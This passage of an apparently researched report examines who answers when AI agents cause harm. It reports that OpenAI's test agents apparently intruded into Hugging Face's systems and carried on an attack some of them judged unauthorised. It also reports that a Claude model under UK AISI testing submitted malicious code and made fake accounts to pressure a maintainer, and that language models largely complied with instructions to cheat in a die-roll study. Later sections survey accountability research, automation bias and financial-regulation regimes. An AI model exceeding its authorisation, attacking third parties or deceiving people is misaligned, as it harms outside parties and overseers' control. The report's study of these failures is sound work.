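According to Nguyen and colleagues, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a subcommittee of the US Senate have opened inquiries into OpenAI. So have the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida, and a group of states acting together. Alabama's inquiry also covers Altman. The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, is also investigating METR and Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

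With so many inquiries, investigators may find out who approved what, and those with legal powers can demand records that OpenAI has not published. But the inquiries have different purposes. A consumer protection agency looks for unfair or deceptive practices, and could clear OpenAI of those without deciding whether anyone had supervised the July tests properly. The Robodebt inquiries had the same problem, as investigators looking for corruption cleared a minister whom the Royal Commission had criticised.

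### Who left OpenAI

Several senior people left OpenAI or stepped back that summer, but the reasons reported at the time had nothing to do with the incidents.

The departure of Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, is the most plausible case of a resignation over the failures. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported it on 11 July and said that one executive would take charge of both research and safety. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems that day, but OpenAI did not realise this until 20 July, so the intrusion cannot have been the reason. The earlier alerts, which began in May, could have been, but Chen gives only the reorganisation as a reason.

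Fidji Simo, the company's second-in-command, had moved to a part-time advisory role the day before because a chronic illness had worsened, according to *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* (Stanciuc, 2026). In August Brad Lightcap left after eight years to "start something new", as Open Magazine's *Meet Brad Lightcap* (2026) puts it. The head of data centres left around the end of the month. OpenAI had already divided most of that job among three other executives, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*.

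Executives, like ministers, can choose which reason they give for leaving, so one of them may have left partly because of the agents. That would still not be a resignation of the ministerial kind, because a person who leaves to acknowledge responsibility has to say so. Nobody at Hugging Face or Services Australia could have taken any of these departures as an acknowledgement of responsibility.

David Robinson's resignation that autumn did concern safety. He says he led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that, in an essay for The Atlantic, he called the company's culture "broken" and argued that its trial-and-error method "guarantees periodic failures". Robinson resembles a minister who resigns over policy, because he was blaming the people in charge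 for the failures rather than taking the blame himself.

### The three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed programmes on the safety team.

Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI publicly attributed the dismissals to a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", but gave no details. It denied dismissing the researchers over safety concerns or for speaking out.

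The three published a letter on 8 October, and Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, sets out what each of them added:

- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her that access for recruitment, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.
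- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced models open to monitoring. He said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared, and believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety before its short-term interests.

They also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, an online news publication. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from these statements. A company may have good grounds for dismissing someone who reads an executive's email or gives an auditor confidential material. OpenAI may be withholding details to protect other employees, or because the details are weak.

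On either account, OpenAI did not dismiss the three for causing the incidents. The only people it is reported to have removed in connection with sensitive safety information included two who had helped investigate what went wrong. If other employees conclude that talking to an outside investigator is dangerous, investigators will learn less from the inquiries that a fault-based rule depends on, even if OpenAI's reasons were sound.

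The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to cut back its work with METR, but OpenAI did not end that work. In mid-November, it announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can remove confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication.

All these departures made the news because OpenAI is famous or because the people who left wanted attention. By early October the company had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and only a small part of those cases had become public. A newspaper search would probably not find a security manager who lost their job over one of them, or a benefits agency director who was quietly moved after an agent went wrong. The record can show that resignation was not the usual response among prominent executives,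 but not how often middle managers lost their posts over an agent's mistakes.

### Whether the agents went rogue

Reports of the July incident often described the agents as "rogue". CBS News, for example, wrote in *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) that a model "went rogue" and hacked Hugging Face on its own. OpenAI wrote of dangerous actions "that no human directed".

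FTC chair Andrew Ferguson thinks companies use human-like language about agents to shield themselves from liability. He argued in September that if somebody tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. *A view from DC*, by Zweifel-Keegan, reports this remark and Ferguson's view that companies' audit trails "tell the real story".

Nguyen and colleagues go further, arguing that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour risk building the company's defence for it. They attribute the agents' actions to decisions by people at OpenAI, who set the goals, loosened the rules for some of the work, ignored or overrode warnings, and restarted the tests. They would treat the incident as a conventional failure of safeguards, for which a company can answer in the usual way.

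The other description is more than public relations. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the incident the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and carrying out such an attack, and complains that few people would face its implications. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target. Unlike Ferguson's tool, these agents were not doing what somebody told them to do.

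OpenAI's evidence about the agents supports this. Some noted that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on, while others refused to join in under the same conditions. Managers' decisions cannot explain that difference, and the Medicare agent was not taking a hacking test at all. An investigator who looked only at the decisions in the table above might recommend better isolation for dangerous tests and overlook a tendency in the agents that also appears in ordinary research tasks.

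Engineers who want to stop the next incident therefore need to study the models. But Nguyen and colleagues have the better argument about who should answer, because people decided where to use the available protections and left them off for this test. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems in the same test when they ran with the instructions and software its customers get. It also found that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

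Nguyen and colleagues overstate their case when they write that there is no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable, because OpenAI's first repairs failed almost at once. But nothing the agents did in early July prevented the company from stopping the tests altogether.

The choice of words also has legal effects. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the main American hacking law applies only when a person accesses a computer intentionally. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, similarly said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking a website is a crime only if somebody does it knowingly. If no human intended the attack, there may be no criminal, but somebody could still have to answer for it. Saying "no human directed it" is like a minister pleading ignorance, which Maxwell Fyfe did not accept as an excuse for failing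 to account to Parliament.

### Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

Information Age notes that Anthropic's agents have also hacked other organisations' websites. At the Sydney hearing, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said the company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. He said it would have reported any breach "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had received the same invitation to the Senate inquiry as Altman, but Orr and an international envoy, Jeffrey Bleich, spoke for the company at this hearing. OpenAI also answered through people below its chief executive.

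In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a public body that tests AI models for the British government, was evaluating the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

In October, the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, which called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Neither organisation could reasonably have left the explanation to the other, since Anthropic had trained the model and the institute had deployed it.

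In replays of the test, the institute told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, and the model attacked just as often. Such a warning would therefore not have prevented the attack, and an official who had failed to write one would have a fair excuse. The decision to let the model reach the real internet is harder to excuse, because blocking its access would have prevented the attack whatever the model's tendencies were.

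This case also fits the ministerial convention most closely. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the department's secretary of state answers to Parliament for it, as Dugdale did for the officials who handled Crichel Down. A strict rule that counted only serious harm would not have required anyone to resign over this dangerous decision, because the software project was lucky enough to escape such harm. A fault-based inquiry could have asked who had approved the internet connection.

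### Officials who misused AI

Officials have also got into trouble for trusting ordinary AI tools. Craig Guildford, the chief constable of West Midlands Police, retired in January 2026 after a dispute over the force's case for barring fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham. The force's evidence included an AI-generated reference to a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

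Guildford first told MPs that an officer had found the match through a Google search, then wrote to say it had come from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The chief inspector of constabulary found much wider faults in how the force had gathered and presented its evidence, and the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced that she had lost confidence in Guildford. AI played a limited part, since he would have been in serious difficulty even without the invented match.

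A person asked Copilot a question, and other people put its answer into an official document without checking it. Copilot itself took no action on the force's behalf, so there was no responsibility gap. Guildford answered for his subordinates' poor work and for giving MPs a wrong account of it. British ministers resign most reliably over the second of these failures, as Amber Rudd did.

South Africa's government withdrew an AI policy because its references included works that did not exist. The fault was easy to prove, as it was at West Midlands Police and in the cases of Australian ministers who lost their posts over small sums. This may be one reason why a nonexistent football match helped to end a police career, although a hostile home secretary had more to do with that, while nobody has acknowledged that the intrusion into Hugging Face ended any careers.

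Officials still sometimes resign because of the post they hold. South Korea's education minister resigned in November 2026 over measures against cheating with AI. The minister had no AI agent under their authority but was in charge of the policy area where the trouble arose. A politician can lose such a post when the public or the president loses patience, but Altman's post depends on a board, and neither Australian Medicare claimants nor Hugging Face users can vote on its members.

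## Experiments on accountability, oversight and blame

No experiment can test whether OpenAI's managers would have stopped the tests sooner in July 2026 if their own jobs had depended on it, but psychologists can study similar questions on a small scale. They tell some people that they will have to answer for their work, tell others nothing, and compare the mistakes. Other researchers describe a disaster to members of the public and ask whom they blame.

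### When accountability improves judgement

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed psychological experiments and found that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder. People need to learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience, without knowing what that audience wants to hear. The audience also needs to be well informed, have a legitimate reason for asking, and care more about sound reasoning than about any particular answer.

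Two experiments that Tetlock published in 1983 show that the effect of accountability depends on its timing and audience. In one, people read evidence from a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to the evidence they read first, as did those who learned only after reading that they would have to justify it. People who knew this before they started reading did not show the bias.

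In the other experiment, people wrote down their thoughts on political questions. Those who expected to explain themselves to someone whose views they didn't know considered more sides of each question. Those who knew the listener was liberal or conservative shifted their opinions toward the listener's. Once people have committed to a position, accountability can also make them look for reasons why they were right, which psychologists call defensive bolstering.

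Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that audiences outside the laboratory, such as managers and voters, are usually known. The named owner in the benefits example would probably know that the minister wanted a smaller backlog, and wanting to please the minister would push the owner towards letting the agent work faster. A demand for answers on the Monday after the harm would come too late to improve the owner's judgement and would be more likely to produce excuses.

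Hall (2015) lists other harms that researchers have linked to accountability, including wasted resources, more age stereotyping and worse performance reviews. Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck that accountability almost always influences how people make decisions, "but it's not always good".

### Judging the decision or the result

People can be held accountable for how they made a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). A fault-based rule for resignations is a form of process accountability, because the inquiry examines how the person oversaw the agent. Strict answerability is the purest form of outcome accountability.

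Early laboratory work mostly favoured process accountability. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, people who had invested in a product that then did badly had to decide how much more to spend on it. Those who expected to defend their reasoning committed less additional money than those who expected to answer for the results. A director who approved an AI agent and will lose their job if it fails may likewise keep it running in the hope of proving the approval right.

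A much longer experiment was a ten-month tournament in which more than a thousand people forecast world events. The organisers randomly assigned them to process accountability, outcome accountability, a mixture of the two, or neither. Outcome accountability produced more accurate forecasts than process accountability, and the gap grew over time, but forecasters under process accountability were better at sharing knowledge that helped other people. The mixture produced better forecasts than process accountability alone and better knowledge sharing than outcome accountability alone.

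Feedback may explain why the results differ. Forecasters learn repeatedly whether they were right, so they can drop a method that fails even if it would impress an examiner. A named owner may go years without a serious harm and learn very little from that. The agency could provide more feedback by rechecking 100 randomly chosen suspensions by the agent each week and holding the owner accountable for the error rate.

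Having to explain a method doesn't reliably improve it. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen made people justify some of their judgements, in tasks where it helps to weigh evidence and in others where it helps to remember similar cases. This changed neither their accuracy nor their approach. A fault-based rule could therefore improve the paperwork without improving oversight, unless the inquiry also tests whether the checks worked.

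### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking other evidence. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong recommendation. The caseworker's approvals in the benefits example were errors of commission.

*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map or a gauge entered the red zone. Half had an aid that displayed prompts. Across 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong prompt for another six. The researchers had told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

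The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong prompts, although the correct information was on the same screen. They made these errors even though they thought, on average, that the aid was right just over 80% of the time, below its actual 94%.

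They also responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 compared with 84 for the other students. An agency could therefore be right to use an AI agent even though its staff will miss errors they would have caught without it.

Skitka's group found that pairs made errors of omission and commission just as often as people working alone. Training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not omission.

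Accountability worked better, but its effect depended on what people were accountable for. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) had students do a similar flight task and told some of them that they would have to justify their performance. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds, but those accountable for reacting quickly or following the target did not. By the same logic, an agency that judged its named owner on the size of the backlog should not expect fewer wrongful suspensions.

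*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports an experiment in which 52 undergraduates searched for targets in a simulated combat task, using a decision aid that was right either 80% or 60% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but not when participants were held accountable.

In *Automation bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional airline pilots through simulated flights and found that imposing accountability on them made no significant difference. The pilots who said they felt accountable anyway double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though this may only mean that careful pilots also feel responsible. Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so having to explain themselves to a researcher may have added little. The same could be true of a senior official.

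Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to remember seeing signals that they would have expected but that had not been there. An inquiry would therefore need the logs, because relying on what the caseworker remembered about the screen could clear or condemn the wrong person, even if everybody told the truth as they recalled it.

### People supervising language models

Newer experiments have had conflicting results on how much accountability and incentives help. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) gave 96 licensed doctors in China ten written cases. For each case, the doctors made a diagnosis, saw the one from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and could change their own if the two differed.

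The researchers told one group of doctors that they bore full responsibility, and another that they shared it equally with the AI's developers. A third group saw a reminder of their responsibility whenever they and the AI disagreed. Doctors with full responsibility got 59.6% of the final diagnoses right, almost the same as the 59.2% in a control group. Those who shared responsibility got 49.6%, and those who saw the reminders got 71.7%.

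The low score for shared responsibility could be chance, although it fits Li and Schnedler's argument that nobody takes charge when a whole team is responsible. With only 24 doctors in each group, full responsibility could also have raised or lowered scores by up to about ten percentage points. The responsibility was also only a statement on a screen, and no patient could sue. The finding about reminders is the most useful for an agency, because the reminders came when the doctor had a decision to make. The caseworker who approved names in batches of 200 never made a separate judgement that could differ from the agent's.

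Financial incentives have had mixed effects on how people use AI advice. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that new incentive schemes significantly reduced overreliance on AI advice among 180 people. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) found that pressure to perform led people to make better use of AI advice, but that explanations of the advice could make people trust it too much.

PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which 450 people solved puzzles with an AI assistant that sometimes gave faulty advice. Half of them could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42% of the faulty advice, compared with 20% for the other half.

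Valerio Capraro, Chiara Marcoccia and their colleagues found a much smaller benefit from money. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, access to AI advice cut people's accuracy from 27% to 9% and raised their confidence from 30% to 76%. The share willing to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%, and paying people for correct answers barely helped.

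The feedback may have mattered more than the bonus in the puzzle experiment. People who have just learned that the AI misled them have a reason to check its next answer, whereas a bonus gives them no information about when to be suspicious. The experiment can't separate the two effects because the same people received both. The caseworker got no feedback until Monday, after all 4,000 suspensions had gone through.

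### Errors that careful people miss

People who want to catch an AI agent's mistakes may not know how. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a hidden way. The researchers recorded what people did, where they looked and how their bodies responded. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Many had made only general checks that could not reveal the problem, and some saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

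This is a problem for fault-based rules. An inquiry would clear these people if it considered only whether the named owner checked the agent's work, but it would fault many of them if it considered whether the check could have found the error, even though they had probably done their best.

Experienced people still have this difficulty. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a review of such research, describes experienced software developers who assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Other people take a fluent style or a list of citations as a sign of accuracy.

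*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had little confidence, where a human check should be most valuable. The model got 76 of them wrong. Showing people the model's two most likely answers made them much more accurate on the questions it had got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on the ones it had got wrong. The researchers did not find the same imbalance when people answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answer.

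The benefits agency could copy that arrangement by having caseworkers judge a sample of files before they see the agent's recommendations. The director can make this change but a caseworker cannot, so threatening whoever designs the check may achieve more than threatening the person who performs it.

### Whom the public blames

Legal scholars have worried that officials could escape blame by following an algorithm and attract more blame by overruling one. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested this with a story about a judge who puts a repeat drunk driver on probation. The driver then kills a pedestrian in another drunken crash. In some versions the judge decides alone, and in others the judge first receives a recommendation of probation or prison from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

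About 2,800 Americans in two samples each read one version of the story. On a 100-point scale, they blamed a judge who followed the algorithm about nine points more than one who decided alone, and a judge who overruled it about six points more. Advice from a probation officer had much the same effect as advice from the algorithm. A repeat with 1,423 people found smaller effects in the same direction, which could have been due to chance. Following the algorithm did not reduce blame in either study.

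People also blamed the algorithm, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. This fits Baum and colleagues' view of responsibility and conflicts with Tibebu and Shemtaga's view that the total amount of responsibility is fixed. Many respondents thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had given up a duty to decide. One said that judges "hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that this belief explains about two-thirds of the extra blame for following the algorithm, but they treat the estimate cautiously.

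Officials may expect more protection from blame than the public gives them. Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expect some of the blame to fall on the recommendation if they are wrong. If so, an agency could correct the mistake simply by announcing beforehand that its officials will answer for what they approve.

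### Punishing people who delegate to machines

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) measured punishment with real money. In a German university laboratory, 149 people solved logic puzzles, and each then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's earnings. The delegate was another person for one group and an algorithm for the other. The algorithm made as many errors as the people in the room. The affected participants could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units (€4), and they chose an amount separately for each possible result.

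| Result | Average reward, human delegate available | Average reward, machine delegate available |
|---|---|---|
| Own work succeeded | 20.28 | 23.78 |
| Delegate succeeded | 20.94 | 27.00 |
| Own work failed | 7.29 | 8.53 |
| Delegate failed | 8.26 | 12.96 |

Participants gave significantly better treatment to people whose machine had failed than to people who had failed by themselves. Treatment did not differ significantly between people who had failed by themselves and people whose human delegate had failed. Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to machines can help people avoid punishment.

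The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. After a failure, delegating to a machine saved people 4.43 units and delegating to a human saved them 0.97, a difference of about 3.5 units, or 35 cents. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. People who delegated successfully to a machine also received 3.22 units more than people who succeeded by themselves, so participants may simply have liked the decision to use the machine.

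*Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) found no difference in punishment between people who acted selfishly on an AI's advice and those who did so on a person's, but observers held the people who followed the AI more responsible.

Control may explain part of the disagreement. The judge in the American story received advice but made the final decision, whereas Feier's delegators handed the work over completely. A caseworker who approves an agent's recommendations is more like the judge. A chief executive who lets the agent suspend payments without approval is more like the delegators, and might be treated more leniently by the public despite giving up more control. The harms also differ greatly, and a death makes people much angrier than the loss of a small payment.

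The results offer little evidence that people will readily accept "the computer did it" as an excuse. Johnson could blame a "mutant algorithm" for the 2020 exam grades and keep Williamson in office because the prime minister decides whether a minister stays, whatever the public thinks.

### Delegating dishonesty

People who give a machine a vague instruction can profit from cheating without explicitly telling it to cheat. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* with a well-known die-roll game. Participants see the results of ten rolls in private and report them, earning one cent per point reported, so they can earn more by lying.

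When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Among those who had a machine report for them, about 75% were honest if they had to specify which number it should report for each roll, about 50% if they chose example data to train it, and about 15% if they only set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit. The results were almost the same in two studies, with 597 and 801 people.

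A chief executive who tells staff to configure an AI agent to clear the backlog by March is similarly setting a goal without spelling out the rules. Nobody has to write "treat a day's silence as refusal", and the executive may never think of the goal as an instruction to treat claimants unfairly. People were much more honest when they had to write explicit rules, which is good evidence for Baum and colleagues' advice that the person in charge should set out the agent's limits in writing.

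In another study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans to. When the instructions called for full cheating, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time. Human agents were much more likely to refuse and report honestly, even though doing so cost them money.

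PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI* reports that the models were less compliant in a tax-evasion game, but that full compliance was still their most common response. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The most effective remedy Köbis and colleagues found was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, added to the end of each user's instructions. Such a ban works only if somebody has anticipated the particular wrong.

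A minister's bad instruction normally passes through officials who may object to it, as Sandra Palmen did at the Dutch tax authority. An AI agent may carry it out without objecting. This is a strong reason to hold the person who sets an agent's goals accountable for them, as well as the person who monitors it.

Feier's participants did not seem to plan ahead to avoid blame. Among those who could delegate to a machine, 56% did, compared with 46% of those who could delegate to a person, a difference that could easily be chance. How badly they thought they had done on the puzzles mattered more. The threat of having to resign deters people who foresee trouble and hope to avoid the blame for it, but it may have much less effect on people who have avoided thinking about what their instructions will lead to.

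### From the laboratory to the chief executive's office

The participants in these experiments stood to gain or lose only a few cents or euros, or had to give an interview, whereas a chief executive could lose a salary, a reputation and a career. Stakes that high might make people more careful than any experiment has found, or more defensive in the way Lerner and Tetlock describe. We can't tell which from experiments with such small stakes.

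The tasks are also closer to the caseworker's job than the chief executive's. Chief executives choose the people who watch gauges and read individual files, decide how much time those people get, and approve limits on what an agent may do. Apart from the forecasting tournament, most of the experiments took about an hour, while the benefits agent ran for six months before it failed. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last.

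Studies of people at work have had less encouraging results than studies of students. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting. Accountability did not always lead them to stress the most accurate information, and sometimes led them to stress what the people they answered to would find acceptable. A chief executive answers to a minister, a board and the newspapers at once, and each may want to hear something different.

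The survey experiments also simplify matters by telling respondents exactly what the judge knew and did. After a real failure, the public hears competing accounts over many months, often from people whose jobs depend on which account is believed. Ozer and colleagues found that the extra blame had no effect on whether people would vote for the judge, so even a clear change in blame may not change who stays in office.

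One registered experiment, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, varies people's accountability for errors made by an AI forecasting tool and is due to run until December 2027. Its participants predict demand for a product, which is also unlike the work of a benefits agency. A large department with dozens of named owners could run a closer test by planting known errors in their agents' work and telling a random half of the owners that senior managers would review which errors they caught.

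## Laws and proposals that make a named manager answerable

Laws on banking, company accounts and food safety already put managers' own money or careers at risk when their organizations do harm. Some are old enough for their effects to have been studied, but few of the studies make good comparisons. The rules for AI agents are newer and mostly weaker.

### How the British banking regime works

By 2013 British regulators had fined only one senior executive over the bank failures of 2008. A parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions, much as Australian ministers later did over Robodebt. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019. It works in five steps:

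1. The firm gives each main area of its business to a named senior manager, whom the regulator approves.
2. A statement of responsibilities sets out in writing what that person is accountable for.
3. If the firm breaks a regulatory rule, the regulator uses the statements to find out whose area it happened in.
4. The regulator then has to prove that this manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach or stop it.
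5. If it succeeds, it can fine the manager, criticise them publicly, suspend them or ban them from the industry.

The regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), can also act against a manager who breaks their code of conduct. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the code requires managers to take reasonable steps to keep the business under effective control. They may delegate work, but they must choose an appropriate person and oversee how that person does it.

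If the benefits agency were a bank, the director's statement might include "automated decisions on payments", and then nobody would need to debate after the weekend whether the suspensions were policy or operations. The regulator would look at what the director did about the agent, including whether they read the trial report and asked for a daily limit. A director who had done both would probably keep the job.

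Parliament first intended to make bank managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, like the shopkeeper in Duff's example of unsafe food. The government dropped this requirement before the regime began, so missing records now weaken the regulator's case instead of the manager's.

There is also a separate crime of recklessly taking a decision that causes a bank to fail, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

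### Few cases and favourable opinions

Sheen reported in *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years* that the FCA had opened 34 investigations under the regime since 2016 and completed one successful action. That action was against Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018, and he kept his job for another three years.

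There may be so few cases because managers became careful, because poor oversight is hard to prove, or because the regulator was timid. The researchers quoted in Money Age's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* rejected the first explanation because the FCA had closed so many cases without taking action. But a regulator should also close a case without action when the manager took reasonable steps. As with British ministers who survived calls to resign, nobody knows how many of these managers had supervised badly.

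A later case is much closer to the problem of AI agents. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and up to 1.9 million people could not use their accounts properly. Paul Pester, the chief executive, left that September, before any regulator had reached a finding. In April 2023, five years after the move, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, who had been chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready and had not done enough to check them.

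The fine was also small compared with what an executive loses by leaving office, but it may still have got other executives' attention. A regulatory specialist quoted by Global Relay says that a board "nods off" when it hears about company fines but listens when its own members could be fined or disqualified. This is one practitioner's impression, and specialists who advise on the regime have some interest in executives fearing it.

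Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement* reports 47 enforcement outcomes in 2025/26, up from 42 the year before. The increase came from criminal convictions, and the figures cover every kind of case, so they do not show how often named managers are held to account.

In the PRA's evaluation of December 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed said that the regime had improved individual behaviour. But an FCA review the year before found that many banks could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business.

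Neither evaluation compared firms under the regime with similar firms outside it. Firms also had good reason to tell their regulator that its rules were working. Even if behaviour improved, larger company fines, tougher capital rules and memories of the 2008 financial crisis could each have contributed. Researchers might learn more by comparing banks with the smaller firms that came under the regime nearly four years later, although those firms knew it was coming and may have changed their behaviour early.

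### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The government decided in 2025 that the regime had become too expensive to run, and it wants to halve the administrative burden. The first changes were modest. According to TLT's *FCA finalises Phase 1 SM&CR reforms*, most took effect on 24 April 2026 and others followed in July and September.

The larger changes need a new law. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in the House of Lords in May, that would let firms notify the regulators of some senior appointments instead of asking for approval. The bill would also remove the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from legislation and let the regulators write their own. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* worry about relying on firms to vet these appointees.

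The bill would also remove the "certification" half of the regime from the law. This half covers employees below the senior managers who can do serious harm in their jobs, such as traders and financial advisers. Firms have had to certify every year that these employees are fit for the work. Mondaq's *Streamlining Senior Manager Accountability* predicted that the regulators would write replacement rules. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the regulators instead proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people, which the FCA thinks would save firms £229.9 million a year. The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) presents the plan as support for growth.

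Senior managers would still have a duty to take reasonable steps under these changes. But the named owner of an AI agent would usually be closer in rank to the certified employees than to the senior managers. Britain may therefore be loosening its checks on staff at that level just as banks begin to need people there who can supervise agents.

### Signing the accounts

The United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that, as far as they know, the report contains no important falsehood. They must also state that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have tested them and have told the auditors about serious weaknesses. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to ten years, or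 up to twenty if the false certification was wilful.

The second part of the certificate makes ignorance a weaker excuse, because an executive who says nobody told them about a fraud has already certified that they built a system for finding out. A chief executive could sign a similar certificate before an AI agent goes live, confirming that somebody has tested it on claimants who do not reply.

Proving what an executive knew is still difficult. Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. His hospital company, HealthSouth, had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion, and five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. A jury acquitted Scrushy of every charge in 2005.

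Economists have tested whether investors valued the signatures. Shortly before the act passed, the stock market regulator ordered the heads of nearly a thousand large companies to swear to their accounts by 14 August 2002. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem compared companies that certified on time with those that did not, and found no real difference in how their shares reacted. Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York looked only at large bank companies and found that their shares rose around the time they certified. The results might differ because banks' accounts are unusually hard for outsiders to read. Investors may also already have known which companies had accounting problems. In any case, share prices over a few days cannot show whether executives later supervised their accountants better.

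The number of American companies correcting their past accounts peaked in 2006 and then fell. Certification may have caused the fall, but so may the same act's other changes, which included creating a new regulator for auditors and making companies test their financial controls.

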